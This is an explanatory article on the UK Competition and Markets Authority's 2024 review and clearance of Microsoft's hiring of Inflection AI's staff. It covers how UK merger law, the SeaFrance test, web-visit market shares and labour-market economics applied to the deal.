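# The UK competition review of Microsoft's 2024 hiring of Inflection AI's staff

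## The deal, the review and the UK rules on mergers

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection AI, a Californian start-up with a chatbot called Pi, and paid for a licence to use the company's technology. Microsoft bought no shares in Inflection, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK, decided on 4 September 2024 that the arrangement was a merger it could examine. It cleared the deal because it saw no realistic prospect of substantial harm to competition.

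The main public record is the text of the CMA's decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). The CMA blacked out every sum of money in the deal, the number of people hired and much of what the companies said about their motives. Press reports fill some of the gaps, mostly by citing unnamed insiders.

The industry calls such a deal an "acqui-hire". The word first meant buying a small company mainly for its staff, often intending to drop its product. It now also covers deals in which the larger company hires the staff directly and licenses the technology but does not buy the start-up's shares. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million* (2024) likened the Inflection deal to an acqui-hire "but without an acquisition". In the Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), Andreas Mundt,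 who heads the German competition authority, gave a definition that better reflects regulators' concerns, in which the buyer hires a young company's skilled specialists and so obtains its potential as a competitor.

### Inflection and its ties to Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. Suleyman had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Simonyan was a researcher known for his work on AlphaZero, a game-playing program. Hoffman, a venture capitalist, also sat on Microsoft's board, and he kept his seat on Inflection's board after the deal. Robison (2024) pointed out in *Why Microsoft’s surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection* that in an ordinary acquisition Hoffman would have had to stand aside.

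Inflection trained its own foundation models, which are AI models trained on vast amounts of data that developers can adapt to many tasks. It used them to build Pi, which it released in May 2023 and offered for free. Inflection marketed Pi as an emotionally intelligent companion, while rivals competed mainly on accuracy. By March 2024 it claimed that Pi had more than a million daily users, according to Hu and Varghese's Reuters report, *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*.

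Microsoft was already a shareholder in Inflection AI and a lender to it when it hired most of the staff. Inflection listed Microsoft among the investors in a first round of $225 million in 2022, and named it first among those leading a second round of $1.3 billion in June 2023. The second round valued the company at $4 billion. Part of the money was for a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia chips, which Inflection was building with the cloud company CoreWeave and called the largest AI cluster in the world. Microsoft had also given Inflection a line of credit.

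### What the companies agreed

Microsoft announced the hires on 19 March 2024. The CMA blacked out the dates of the negotiations, but its footnotes cite a letter of intent dated 1 March and Microsoft board papers dated 12 March. The deal had five parts.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced the hires to employees in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (Nadella, 2024). The recruits would work in a new division, Microsoft AI, which would be responsible for Copilot (Microsoft's own AI assistant) and other consumer products. Suleyman would run the division, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. Nadella wrote that "several members" of Inflection's team were coming too, but Reuters reported that most of a 70-person team went, and the CMA concluded that almost all of them did. Each person received a separate offer, and no offer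 depended on how many colleagues accepted.

Microsoft also took a licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the day of signing. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection still owned its models and could license them to others.

For a further fee, Inflection and its shareholders waived any claims against Microsoft for soliciting and hiring the staff. A company that hires nearly all of a rival's staff in one week can expect a lawsuit, so Microsoft made the waiver a condition of its job offers.

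The other two parts kept Inflection running. Microsoft enlarged Inflection's existing line of credit and lifted restrictions on how the company could spend the money. Under a transition services agreement, Microsoft also committed to lend Inflection some of the engineers it had just hired, who would provide technical support for a limited period.

The CMA recorded that Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters. It counted this as part of the deal's overall impact, but did not rely on it in finding that the deal was a merger. Inflection now had far more computing capacity than its remaining staff could use. Bloomberg reported that the company was trying to offload some of this capacity and wanted a partial refund from CoreWeave.

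### The price

The Information, a technology news outlet, was first to report a price of about $650 million. Bloomberg broke this down into $620 million for the licence and around $30 million for the waiver. According to Fast Company's *Microsoft's Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion*, the two companies confirmed the $620 million and put the waiver at $33 million. The article's higher figure comes from an unnamed source, who included the pay of the people Microsoft hired. Suleyman's pay depended partly on his stake in Inflection, so some of it looks like a substitute for what a founder would get for his shares in an ordinary sale.

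Much of the fee was to go to Inflection's investors. Fast Company reported that they were promised $1.50 for every dollar from the first funding round and $1.10 for every dollar from the second, and it also reported an internal estimate of $380 million for buying back shares. These figures seem inconsistent, since $1.10 on each dollar of the $1.3 billion round in 2023 would come to $1.43 billion, more than twice the fee. This may be partly because that round was a mix of cash and cloud credit, as Hu and Varghese reported, and because Microsoft was itself one of the investors.

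The only official figure comes from Germany, where the competition authority can review some deals based on their value, provided the target does enough business in the country. The Bundeskartellamt examined the contracts and found that Microsoft had paid more than €400 million. It dropped the case because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users. The €400 million figure is the threshold in German law, so the finding is consistent with the press reports but does not confirm the exact sum.

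### The reasons each side gave

Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright was never an option, because a purchase would have brought no real synergies. It said it already had Copilot and had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this "to an extent". Some of them also pointed to other motives, which the CMA redacted.

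A less flattering explanation is that Microsoft wanted to avoid a long competition review. US regulators were already looking into its partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Robison could not imagine Microsoft buying Inflection without a challenge. A Microsoft spokesperson declined to discuss whether the company had designed the deal for this purpose, according to Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech*. Both explanations could be true, since a company that wants only the people has little reason to buy the rest, and may also hope to avoid an investigation by not buying it.

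Inflection presented the deal as a shift to business customers. In *The new Inflection* (2024), published the same day, Inflection AI said it would concentrate on its "AI studio", which built and tuned custom models for businesses, and would offer its latest model through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Pi would continue with no immediate changes. Sean White, formerly head of research and development at Mozilla, became chief executive. A year later he was still pursuing business customers, according to Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025).

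Suleyman was more blunt, telling Bloomberg that week that Inflection had not found an effective business model. A witness whose name the CMA withheld similarly told it that the deal let the former team go on building consumer AI with Microsoft's money, while what remained of Inflection turned to serving businesses. The CMA found the evidence broadly consistent with the main reasons the various parties had given for the deal.

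### How UK merger law works

The *Enterprise Act 2002* governs merger review in the UK. Companies generally do not have to notify the CMA of a merger or wait for its approval, according to The Global Legal Post's *Law Over Borders Comparative Guide* (2026). Microsoft could therefore announce and complete the deal on the same day. The CMA can still open a case on its own initiative, so the buyer bears the risk of a later investigation.

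Before it can consider harm, the CMA has to establish that there is a "relevant merger situation". This takes three steps.

1. Two or more enterprises must have ceased to be distinct, meaning that they have come under common ownership or control. An enterprise is the activities, or part of the activities, of a business, whatever legal entity carries them on. A buyer who picks up only loose assets has not normally acquired one.
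2. The deal must pass a test of size. When the CMA decided the case there were two, and either would do. The turnover test required the target to have UK turnover above £70 million. The share of supply test required the merged businesses to supply at least 25% of some category of goods or services in the UK, or a substantial part of it, with the deal adding to that share.
3. The CMA must be in time. For a completed merger, it has four months to refer the case for an in-depth investigation, counted from completion or from the date when the material facts became known, whichever is later.

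Control in the first step has three levels. The highest is a majority of the votes, and the next is a smaller holding that decides matters in practice. The lowest is "material influence", the ability to influence another company's policy without controlling it. The law presumes material influence at a 25% shareholding, and the CMA can find it at about 15%. Throughout the review, the CMA counted ChatGPT among Microsoft's products, on the basis that Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it material influence over OpenAI.

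Inflection's UK turnover was too small for the turnover test, so the case depended on the share of supply test. For that test, the CMA may use any reasonable description of the goods or services, even if it does not match an economic market. The CMA also chooses how to measure share. The Act lists value, cost, price, quantity, capacity, number of workers and "some other criterion, of whatever nature". For a free chatbot, the CMA measured share by website visits. The deal must increase the combined share, but an increase of any size is enough.

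Parliament has since changed the thresholds. Under the current text of section 23, *Relevant merger situations*, the turnover threshold is £100 million, and the share of supply test applies only if at least one of the businesses has UK turnover above £10 million. Microsoft alone would meet that condition. A third test requires one business to have at least 33% of supply and more than £350 million of UK turnover, but does not require the deal to increase that share.

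A relevant merger situation allows the CMA to investigate whether a deal is harmful, but does not establish that it is. The CMA looks for a "substantial lessening of competition", which means that customers end up with higher prices, worse products or less innovation because two businesses no longer compete. At phase 1, the initial review, the CMA has 40 working days to decide whether there is a realistic prospect of such harm. If there is, it must normally refer the deal to phase 2, an in-depth investigation of 24 weeks or more, unless the companies offer an acceptable remedy. Phase 2 applies a stricter standard, under which harm has to be more likely than not. The Inflection deal did not go to phase 2 because the CMA judged Inflection too weak a competitor for its loss to meet even the lower standard.

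### The course of the review

The CMA found the deal through its own mergers intelligence team, which monitors the press, company filings and complaints for deals that companies have not notified. The decision cites a request for information to Microsoft dated 22 March 2024, three days after the announcement.

From 24 April to 9 May the CMA invited comments from anyone interested on the Inflection deal, Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral AI, and Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The CMA (2024) stressed that an invitation to comment does not start a formal review or mean that it has jurisdiction. A coalition of civil society groups replied with Article 19's *CMA’s invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024), which called the three deals "the next wave of roll-ups in the AI industry" and argued for investigating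 them.

The four-month limit would have expired around 19 July, but two extensions moved it to 20 September. The companies agreed to one of 20 working days. The other ran from 9 May to 12 June, because the parties had failed to comply with formal notices demanding information. The CMA used the statutory phrase "with or without reasonable excuse", so it made no finding about blame. The extra time mattered because the CMA opened its phase 1 inquiry only on 16 July, about three days before the original limit.

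Microsoft responded publicly to the inquiry by telling Reuters that hiring talent "promotes competition and should not be treated as a merger", as Tech Monitor reported. It had made the same case at length in a letter to the CMA dated 15 July. During the review, the CMA read internal documents from both companies and spoke to Inflection's investors, competitors and potential customers. Suleyman gave CMA staff a "teach-in" on the industry and Inflection's activities before the deal.

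The CMA announced its clearance on 4 September, before the phase 1 deadline of 11 September, with a summary of its reasons. It published the full text of the decision on 24 October (*Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024).

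## Whether hiring a team can count as a merger

Before the CMA could consider harm, it had to show that Microsoft had acquired an enterprise, meaning at least part of Inflection's activities, and that the combined businesses passed the 25% share of supply test. Microsoft disputed both points.

### Microsoft's case

Microsoft mainly argued that it had hired people, not bought a business. It described the staff as "factors of production", economists' term for inputs such as labour and equipment. Those who joined Microsoft each chose to resign from Inflection and accepted a separate offer. No offer depended on another, and Microsoft set no minimum number of acceptances, so nobody knew in advance how many people would come. Some staff stayed at Inflection and some went to other employers. Microsoft contrasted this with a deal in which buyer and seller agree to move a workforce, and with a transfer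 under TUPE, the UK regulations that carry employees' contracts over to the buyer when a business changes hands. It said that poaching staff is an important part of a free and competitive labour market.

Microsoft described the licence as protection against lawsuits. The recruits knew how Inflection's technology worked, and without a licence they could not safely use that knowledge in their new jobs. Inflection kept its models, Pi, and Pi's users and their data, and Microsoft had no plan to move those users to Copilot. Microsoft concluded that Inflection still controlled the "commercial destiny" of its business. On 26 August 2024 Inflection announced that it would limit free use of Pi to save computing power while it built its product for businesses. Four days later Microsoft wrote to the CMA that this decision was further evidence of Inflection's control.

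Microsoft also argued that Inflection had been a single "AI studio" whose consumer and business sides could not be separated, because Pi showed what the technology could do and business customers were supposed to pay for it. Microsoft said it had not continued any such business, because the recruits worked only on projects centred on Copilot.

Microsoft argued that only an enterprise can have a share under the share of supply test. Employees do not own or offer a chatbot, it said, so they had no share for the CMA to measure, and hiring them added nothing to Microsoft's share.

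### The SeaFrance test

Both sides relied on a Supreme Court case about cross-Channel ferries, *Société Coopérative de Production SeaFrance SA v The Competition and Markets Authority* (2015). Lord Sumption, writing for a unanimous court, explained why UK merger law does not cover purchases of "bare assets". A company that buys equipment or hires workers a rival once used is growing organically, and the law is meant not to discourage such growth, even when the purchase might harm competition. US merger law does not make this distinction.

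SeaFrance ran ferries between Dover and Calais until November 2011. A French court ordered its liquidation in January 2012, and most of its employees lost their jobs. That July, Groupe Eurotunnel, which operates the Channel Tunnel, acquired the ships, brand and customer lists in an arrangement with a cooperative of former SeaFrance workers. The service restarted in August, and 80% to 90% of its staff had worked for SeaFrance. SeaFrance's parent, the French state railway, had agreed to pay up to €25,000 for each former SeaFrance employee a new employer hired. The highest payment was for jobs on the same ships in a similar service.

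The CMA decided that this was a merger. The Court of Appeal disagreed by a majority, because in its view the redundancies had ended the crews' connection with SeaFrance and the new operator had simply hired people who were available. The Supreme Court restored the CMA's finding and set out two conditions for treating assets as an enterprise:

1. The assets must give the buyer more than it could have obtained by buying equipment and hiring staff separately on the market.
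2. The extra benefit must come from the fact that the old business had used those assets together.

Sumption accepted "economic continuity" as the underlying idea. He thought the Court of Appeal had paid too much attention to the employment contracts. If SeaFrance had kept its crews on paid leave instead of dismissing them, the legal position would have been different, but the buyers would have gained the same thing economically. The €25,000 payments helped show this because they linked the crews' old jobs to their new ones.

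This made it hard for Microsoft to rely on its recruits having resigned and signed new contracts. But SeaFrance's buyers had also acquired ships, a brand and goodwill, and all sides in that case agreed that the CMA's finding required both the ships and the crews. Microsoft acquired no product, brand or customers, and Inflection was still trading. The CMA therefore had to apply the test to a deal whose main asset was a group of people.

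### The CMA's answer

The CMA found that Inflection's main activity before the deal was developing "personal AI" for consumers. This occupied most of the staff, while the offer to businesses was at an early stage. The Act covers "part of the activities" of a business, so the CMA did not have to show that the whole AI studio had continued inside Microsoft. This seems a good answer to Microsoft's argument that the consumer and business sides were inseparable. Even if Pi needed revenue from business customers, developing a consumer chatbot was still a recognisable part of what Inflection did.

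Almost all of Inflection's team moved to Microsoft, including engineers, product designers and support staff, and took their collective know-how with them. The CMA reasoned that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete, so intellectual property is unlikely to keep its value unless a skilled team keeps developing the product. It therefore saw the team as the core of a business that makes foundation models or chatbots. The CMA concluded that acquiring Inflection's core team and its know-how "would be sufficient in itself" to count as acquiring an enterprise.

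On this reasoning, the CMA's finding did not depend on the licence or the computing clusters, but the CMA said the licence reinforced it. The licence covered all of Inflection's intellectual property relevant to foundation models and chatbots, so the team could continue its earlier work. Microsoft's explanation that the licence prevented lawsuits does not really contradict this, since letting the team keep using that work also helps them continue it. The CMA also pointed to the transition agreement, under which Microsoft lent engineers back to Inflection. This is strong evidence against Microsoft's account, because Inflection supposedly still had the business but needed help from its former staff to run it.

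The CMA then applied the two SeaFrance conditions. It found that Microsoft had obtained a team with established projects, priorities and ways of working, which could start on Copilot immediately, including work on emotional intelligence, the feature that had set Pi apart. Microsoft would not have gained these advantages by hiring the same number of engineers from many different companies, and the team had them because its members had worked together at Inflection. The CMA cited Microsoft's board papers, Suleyman's remarks to Inflection's staff on the day of the announcement and internal documents from both companies. It blacked out nearly all the quotations, so outsiders cannot check how closely the team's work at Microsoft followed Inflection's plans.

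Finally, the CMA considered the separate job offers. It said that Microsoft's willingness to hire people individually was to be expected when companies compete hard for AI staff, and that new contracts did not change the "economic reality" that the core team had moved. Microsoft had made no offers until the waiver was in place, and the letter of intent contained commitments by both companies meant to keep the team together.

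The form of the contracts mattered so little largely because of the waiver. It meant that Inflection was accepting money to let its team go, which looks much more like a sale. Microsoft's description of individuals changing jobs would be more convincing without it. The payments in SeaFrance linked the old and new employers in a similar way, although the CMA did not make that comparison.

### How far the reasoning reaches

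The law firm Weil called the decision a "significant expansion" in how the CMA applies its powers. The CMA's guidance already said that a transfer of employees alone might be enough, but according to Weil the CMA had never considered an acqui-hire of this kind. Weil added that not every transfer of employees will qualify. The Competition Commission, one of the CMA's predecessors, had written in its 2013 report on SeaFrance that key staff might constitute an enterprise in skilled service industries.

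A harder case would be a company that hired a rival's team with no waiver and no licence. Something close to this nearly happened in November 2023, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft announced that it had hired him to lead a new research laboratory. A large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him, and Microsoft publicly offered to hire any who wanted to come. Altman returned to OpenAI within days, so the mass move did not happen. Microsoft already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, but it would have hired the team without a waiver from OpenAI.

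If the team and its know-how are enough on their own, a mass move like that could be a merger even if the old employer objected. But the CMA is less definite in the summary of its decision, where it wrote only that acquiring a team "even without further assets" may fall within its powers. The CMA's guidance of December 2025 cites the Inflection decision as an example, but lists "the accompanying licensing arrangements" among the things that were together sufficient. In the decision itself, the licence only reinforced a finding the CMA had already made. The difference may just be loose drafting, but a company that had hired a team without a licence could use it to argue that the CMA has narrowed its position.

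Under the guidance, a group of employees also counts only where its know-how allows a particular business activity to continue. Intellectual property and know-how are unlikely to be enough on their own unless the CMA can link them to recent revenue, or to revenue expected without much further development. There is no minimum size, so a small team could qualify if it carried on a distinct activity. A few researchers hired from different projects at a large laboratory would normally not qualify.

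A raid without the employer's agreement would also be harder to fit within the SeaFrance test. Sumption used hiring people on the open market as his example of acquiring no enterprise. The CMA would have to show that the team arrived largely intact and continued the same work, and the threat of lawsuits might keep the team from using much of what it knew. In Inflection's case, the CMA noted that the agreements ensured the staff could keep using their know-how. The decision is therefore a strong precedent for treating the hiring of nearly a whole team as a merger when the employer is paid to consent, but a much weaker one for a hostile raid.

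After the CMA cleared the deal, Microsoft had little reason to contest in court whether the hiring counted as a merger. In a future challenge, the judges would decide for themselves what "enterprise" means, but under SeaFrance they could overturn the CMA's application of that meaning to the facts only if it was irrational.

### The share of supply calculation

For the 25% test, the CMA used UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, the last full month before the deal. The figures came from SimilarWeb, a company that estimates web traffic, and the CMA published them only as ranges.

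| Chatbot | Share of UK web visits, February 2024 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60–70% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0–5% |
| Pi | 0–5% |
| All three, as published by the CMA | 60–70% |
| Copilot and Pi only, calculated from the ranges | at most 10% |

The last row is calculated from the published ranges and does not appear in the decision. It shows that Microsoft's own chatbot and Pi were well below 25% on this measure. The deal passed the test only because the CMA counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as part of Microsoft. The CMA has wide discretion and might have found another way to reach 25%, but it did not publish one.

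Microsoft's objection that it had not acquired Pi also applies here. The CMA answered that the enterprise was the team, which had supplied chatbots through Pi before the deal and was now doing so by developing Copilot. It used Pi's visits just before the deal as the best available measure of the team's strength. Using those visits follows from the finding that the team was an enterprise, but it is still somewhat artificial, because the Act's test concerns what the merged businesses will supply after the merger, and Pi's visitors were still visiting a website that belonged to Inflection. If the CMA had accepted Microsoft's approach, though, a buyer could avoid the test by hiring the people who make a product without acquiring the product itself.

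The data had other weaknesses. Microsoft chose the 14 chatbots it supplied figures for on an "ad-hoc best-efforts basis" and said the list was incomplete. SimilarWeb's figures covered website visits but not use through mobile apps. They also left out chatbots built into other software, such as Copilot in Microsoft 365, so they may understate Copilot's share. The CMA also collected figures for monthly active users, but some important competitors were missing and it could not calculate shares from them.

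Counting the missing chatbots would probably not change the result. The combined share would fall from 60–70% to below 25% only if chatbots outside the list had about 1.4 to 1.8 times as many visits as all 14 on it combined, which is more than twice ChatGPT's traffic. The CMA made a similar check, with the figures redacted, and concluded that there was a realistic prospect that the test was met. App use is harder to assess because the CMA published no figures for it, but ChatGPT's lead was so large that including apps would have to change the shares considerably to alter the result.

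The government wants to restrict this kind of calculation. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, it proposes to remove the catch-all "some other criterion" from the Act's list of measures and leave the six specific ones. Web visits might still count as a measure of quantity, but companies would have more room to dispute that. The Global Legal Post reported that the reforms were confirmed in May 2026, with legislation expected to follow.

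### Counting ChatGPT as part of Microsoft

The CMA counted ChatGPT toward Microsoft's share of supply on the basis of material influence, which is enough under UK merger law to treat two businesses as no longer distinct. Microsoft can have material influence without running ChatGPT or receiving all its profits. The CMA counted all of ChatGPT's visits rather than a fraction based on Microsoft's stake. Microsoft did not address its investment in OpenAI in its submissions on share of supply.

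The CMA was still investigating the OpenAI partnership when it decided the Inflection case. It stated in a footnote that it had not reached a view on whether that partnership was a merger it could review. This was awkward because the Inflection case depended on part of the answer.

On 5 March 2025, the CMA found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. Microsoft had acknowledged this in a submission dated 7 May 2024, four months before the Inflection decision. OpenAI had at first denied it. Microsoft's acknowledgement supports the Inflection calculation better than the 2025 finding does, because in that finding the CMA was agreeing with its own earlier one. The acknowledgement also helped Microsoft in the OpenAI case, because influence dating from 2019 was too old for the CMA to review.

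The remaining question in the OpenAI case was whether Microsoft had since gained "de facto control", meaning the ability to determine OpenAI's policy and not just influence it. The CMA had opened that investigation after Altman's dismissal and return. It concluded that Microsoft had helped to bring him back but had not driven events. By early 2025 OpenAI had also raised money from other investors and gained more freedom to buy computing power elsewhere. The CMA found that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it, so there was no new merger to review.

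This does not undermine the Inflection decision, which needed only material influence, but the result is odd. The CMA could use Microsoft's influence over the UK's most popular chatbot to review the hiring of a much smaller rival's staff, but could not review how Microsoft had gained that influence. The CMA had chosen not to investigate in 2019, when the AI industry was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut?* noted that the time limit for investigating had long since expired.

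## Whether the deal reduced competition

Once the CMA had decided that the deal was a merger, it had to judge whether customers would be worse off when Inflection stopped competing with Microsoft. It examined whether the deal would weaken competition in consumer chatbots, where Pi had competed with Copilot and ChatGPT, and in foundation models for businesses, which Inflection had only begun to offer. The CMA treated both markets as global and again counted OpenAI's products with Microsoft's.

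Either harm could include the loss of future competition. The CMA can find harm to innovation without showing that the smaller company's planned products would have succeeded.

The CMA also needed a baseline for what would have happened without the deal. It used the market as it stood before the deal, because nobody proposed an alternative. If anything, this made it easier to find harm. Witnesses the CMA did not name described difficulties at Inflection, and if the baseline had assumed that the company would shrink or give up on Pi, there would have been even less competition for the deal to remove. The CMA considered those difficulties later, when it assessed how strong a rival Inflection could have become.

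### The evidence on consumer chatbots

Pi ranked 10th of the 14 chatbots in the web-visit data for February 2024, well behind the ninth. Its share of UK visits stayed about the same from January to April, while visits to many of its rivals grew. Claude's share, for example, rose from the 0–5% range to 5–10%. The CMA accepted that such figures are of little use for predicting the future of a market in which companies constantly launch new products, and used them mainly as a sign of Inflection's size.

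The trend also covers only two full months before the deal, January and February, which is a short period for judging a chatbot less than a year old. Microsoft announced the hires on 19 March, so the figures for April and part of March describe Pi after it had lost its team. The CMA said its figures for monthly active users showed a similar trend, but it blacked out the details.

The companies' internal documents are better evidence, because they show which rivals worried managers. Microsoft regularly compared its products with those of several competitors, but its documents rarely mentioned Inflection, and the CMA found no sign that Microsoft had responded to Inflection's plans. At another company, whose name the CMA withheld, a few documents from late 2022 to mid-2023 described Inflection as a potential competitor in artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match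 people at most intellectual tasks. Later documents tended to stress how the two companies differed. Inflection released Pi in May 2023, so the unnamed company's interest seems to have faded around the time Inflection had a product to sell.

The CMA also asked other AI developers about Inflection. Some called it one of many competitors, and others did not know it well enough to comment. Two said its main strengths included its engineers and managers. None offered evidence on whether Pi could have become a stronger product, so the CMA had to judge Pi's prospects from other sources.

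### Pi's emotional intelligence

Inflection claimed that Pi differed from other chatbots mainly in its emotional intelligence, which the industry calls "EQ". This meant picking up on a user's mood and replying in a warm, conversational way. Inflection had invested heavily in EQ through fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and believed the company led the field.

Rivals disagreed about how much EQ mattered. One told the CMA it was very important for chatbots, while another thought it would remain a marginal advantage at best. Some expected it to become more important as chatbots improved. Several said Inflection was not unique, and one named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Character.ai as chatbots with good EQ of different kinds.

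Standard benchmarks such as MMLU measure general knowledge, but there was no objective measure of EQ. Partly for this reason, almost all the competitors gave no opinion on how good Inflection's EQ was. The CMA therefore relied on how competitors had behaved. They had not reacted to Pi's EQ, and the CMA thought they could easily copy many of the features Inflection was developing if consumers came to value them.

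Evidence about rivals' behaviour was a sensible substitute for a test, but it cannot show whether rivals ignore a feature because it is unimportant or because they have not yet seen its importance. The second possibility is more worrying with a young company.

### The evidence on models for businesses

Inflection had invited businesses to join a waiting list for access to its model, but few of its internal papers discussed this plan, and those that did treated it as secondary to Pi. The published decision reports the views of two potential customers. One, which had considered testing Inflection's model, said that rivals were developing faster and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could offer a similar personality. The other saw nothing that made Inflection stand out.

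Two customers are a small sample, but Inflection had barely started selling and had few customers to ask. The CMA acknowledged that EQ might be more useful in customer service than elsewhere, which could have helped Inflection. Even so, Microsoft routinely tracked other suppliers of AI models for businesses in its documents, but not Inflection. The case for clearance was probably easier to make here than for chatbots, because Inflection had so little business to lose.

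Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, wrote on LinkedIn that Inflection was "not a strong competitor" to Copilot or ChatGPT, according to City AM's *CMA clears Microsoft and Inflection AI partnership after merger ruling*.

### The Dutch authority's concerns

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) was more concerned. It had asked the European Commission to investigate, but withdrew the request after a court ruling on the Commission's powers. In *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, the ACM said it feared that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative new entrant, which might leave consumers and businesses with fewer options and make other companies less likely to enter the market. It added that Inflection's user base had grown substantially in a short time because of Pi's success.

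The last point and the CMA's finding could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Pi grew fast by Inflection's count, reaching more than a million daily users by March 2024 after launching in May 2023. The CMA looked at Pi's share of UK visits in early 2024, when rivals were growing too. ACM gave no figures or dates, so its claim does little to weaken the CMA's finding.

ACM had not investigated the deal and was explaining why it had wanted an investigation. Its chairman, Martijn Snoep, said it "remains to be seen" whether the deal would have any negative consequences in the Netherlands. The CMA had access to internal documents and still found little competition between the two companies. ACM's concern about losing a new entrant remains reasonable in principle, because the CMA had much better evidence on Inflection's position in 2024 than on its prospects.

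### The market for AI specialists

Becker, Bien and Doganoglu raised a different objection in their 2025 blog article *Microsoft/Inflection*, arguing that authorities reviewing such hires should also examine the market for scarce specialists. The staff may get a pay rise when they move, but the deal can remove an employer that would have competed for them later. The CMA's decision describes expertise as an important input for AI developers, but neither of the harms it tested concerned pay or working conditions.

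The argument draws on an economic model in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, 2024). Monopsony power is the buyer's version of monopoly power, and an employer with few competitors for workers can use it to pay them less. The model addresses why, in an acqui-hire, a company that wants only a start-up's staff would pay the start-up's investors at all when it could just offer the staff more money.

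Suppose an engineer produces 10 units of value at a start-up and would produce 15 at a large company. She likes the start-up and would want 3 units of extra pay to leave. The lowest wage either employer can pay is 4. If the large company tries to hire her directly, the start-up will bid up to 10 to keep her, so the large company must pay her 13. If it buys the start-up first, it has no rival bidder. It pays the investors 6, the profit they would have made by keeping her at a wage of 4, and then pays her 4.

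| | Direct hiring | Buying the start-up first |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to the engineer | 13 | 4 |
| Paid to the start-up's investors | 0 | 6 |
| Left for the large company | 2 | 5 |

The engineer is 9 units worse off than with direct hiring, while the investors gain 6 and the large company gains 3. The purchase can also be wasteful. If she would produce only 12 at the large company, direct hiring would fail, because she would want at least 13 to move. Buying the start-up would still be profitable, so she would end up in a job where she creates less value overall, counting her own enjoyment of the work.

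The result does not depend on the 3 units for enjoying her job. In a more general version of the model, the large company can threaten to poach the staff if the purchase falls through. This lowers the start-up's price, so buying it can be the cheaper option even when the staff have no attachment to it.

Microsoft's deal falls between the two columns. Microsoft made individual job offers, as in direct hiring, but it also paid Inflection for a waiver and a licence, and much of that money was to go to investors. An employer that accepts money to let its team leave is unlikely to bid hard to keep them. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Acquihires* (2025), the same economists apply their argument to such deals, which they call "reverse acquihires". They argue that paying the investors can remove the workers' main alternative employer in these deals too.

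The model fits less well in other respects. It assumes that only a few employers can make full use of a specialist's skills, and Bar-Isaac and colleagues note that competition from other buyers would make the strategy less attractive. There was plenty of competition for AI staff. The CMA found that developers were offering large pay packages to attract skilled staff, and Microsoft said that some of Inflection's employees had gone to other companies. Removing one employer of about 70 people would probably not have given Microsoft much power over pay. The model also predicts that acqui-hires are more likely when the start-up is small, and the paper cites a study of 98 technology deals in which the average team had about six people.

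The salaries Microsoft paid Inflection's former staff would be useful evidence, but the CMA redacted them. Fast Company reported a total of more than $1 billion, including that pay. This does not suggest that Microsoft was holding wages down, although some of the pay may have replaced shares in Inflection.

In *Monopolizing Minds*, He and Xue (2025) used US census data to follow individual inventors. They found that where a merger made an already concentrated labour market more concentrated, inventors earned less, produced fewer patents and changed jobs less often. This supports Becker and colleagues' view that authorities should check for such effects. It is weaker evidence that the Inflection deal caused harm, because nobody has shown that the market for AI researchers was concentrated in this way.

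The CMA has since heard the argument. Nocke, Bar-Isaac and Johnson (2025) prepared slides on the model for a workshop at the CMA in London in February 2025, five months after the clearance. They illustrated the value of a rival employer to staff with the threat by OpenAI's employees to follow Altman to Microsoft.

### A valuable team and a weak competitor

The CMA found that Inflection's team was valuable enough to count as a business, but that Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter. These findings are compatible because they rest on different tests. A business of any size can be an enterprise if its activity continues under the buyer, while harm depends on whether customers would still have good alternatives. A witness told the CMA that Inflection's team had a strong reputation but that other teams were just as strong. If so, Microsoft gained a lot by hiring the team,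 and customers could still turn to other teams' products.

Inflection was also better at building models than at winning users. The CMA accepted that Pi was broadly comparable to many competitors in general intelligence and accuracy. But Pi was free, had few users and competed with companies that already reached millions of people. Microsoft argued that subscriptions were unlikely to raise enough money to fund new models. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also said that Inflection had struggled to find a market despite its talent and backing. The team could therefore be worth more to Microsoft, which had the money and customers that Inflection lacked.

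The CMA's assessment of Inflection's ability to innovate is harder to accept. It concluded that Inflection had no strong "innovation capabilities" compared with its competitors and would probably continue to struggle. That may be right, but the published evidence is thin. Competitors gave no views on Inflection's prospects, and their lack of interest in Pi is weak evidence of what the team might have built next. In deciding that the team was a business, the CMA had itself stressed that AI products quickly become obsolete without skilled people to develop them, which suggests that the team's future work mattered more than Pi's popularity in early 2024.

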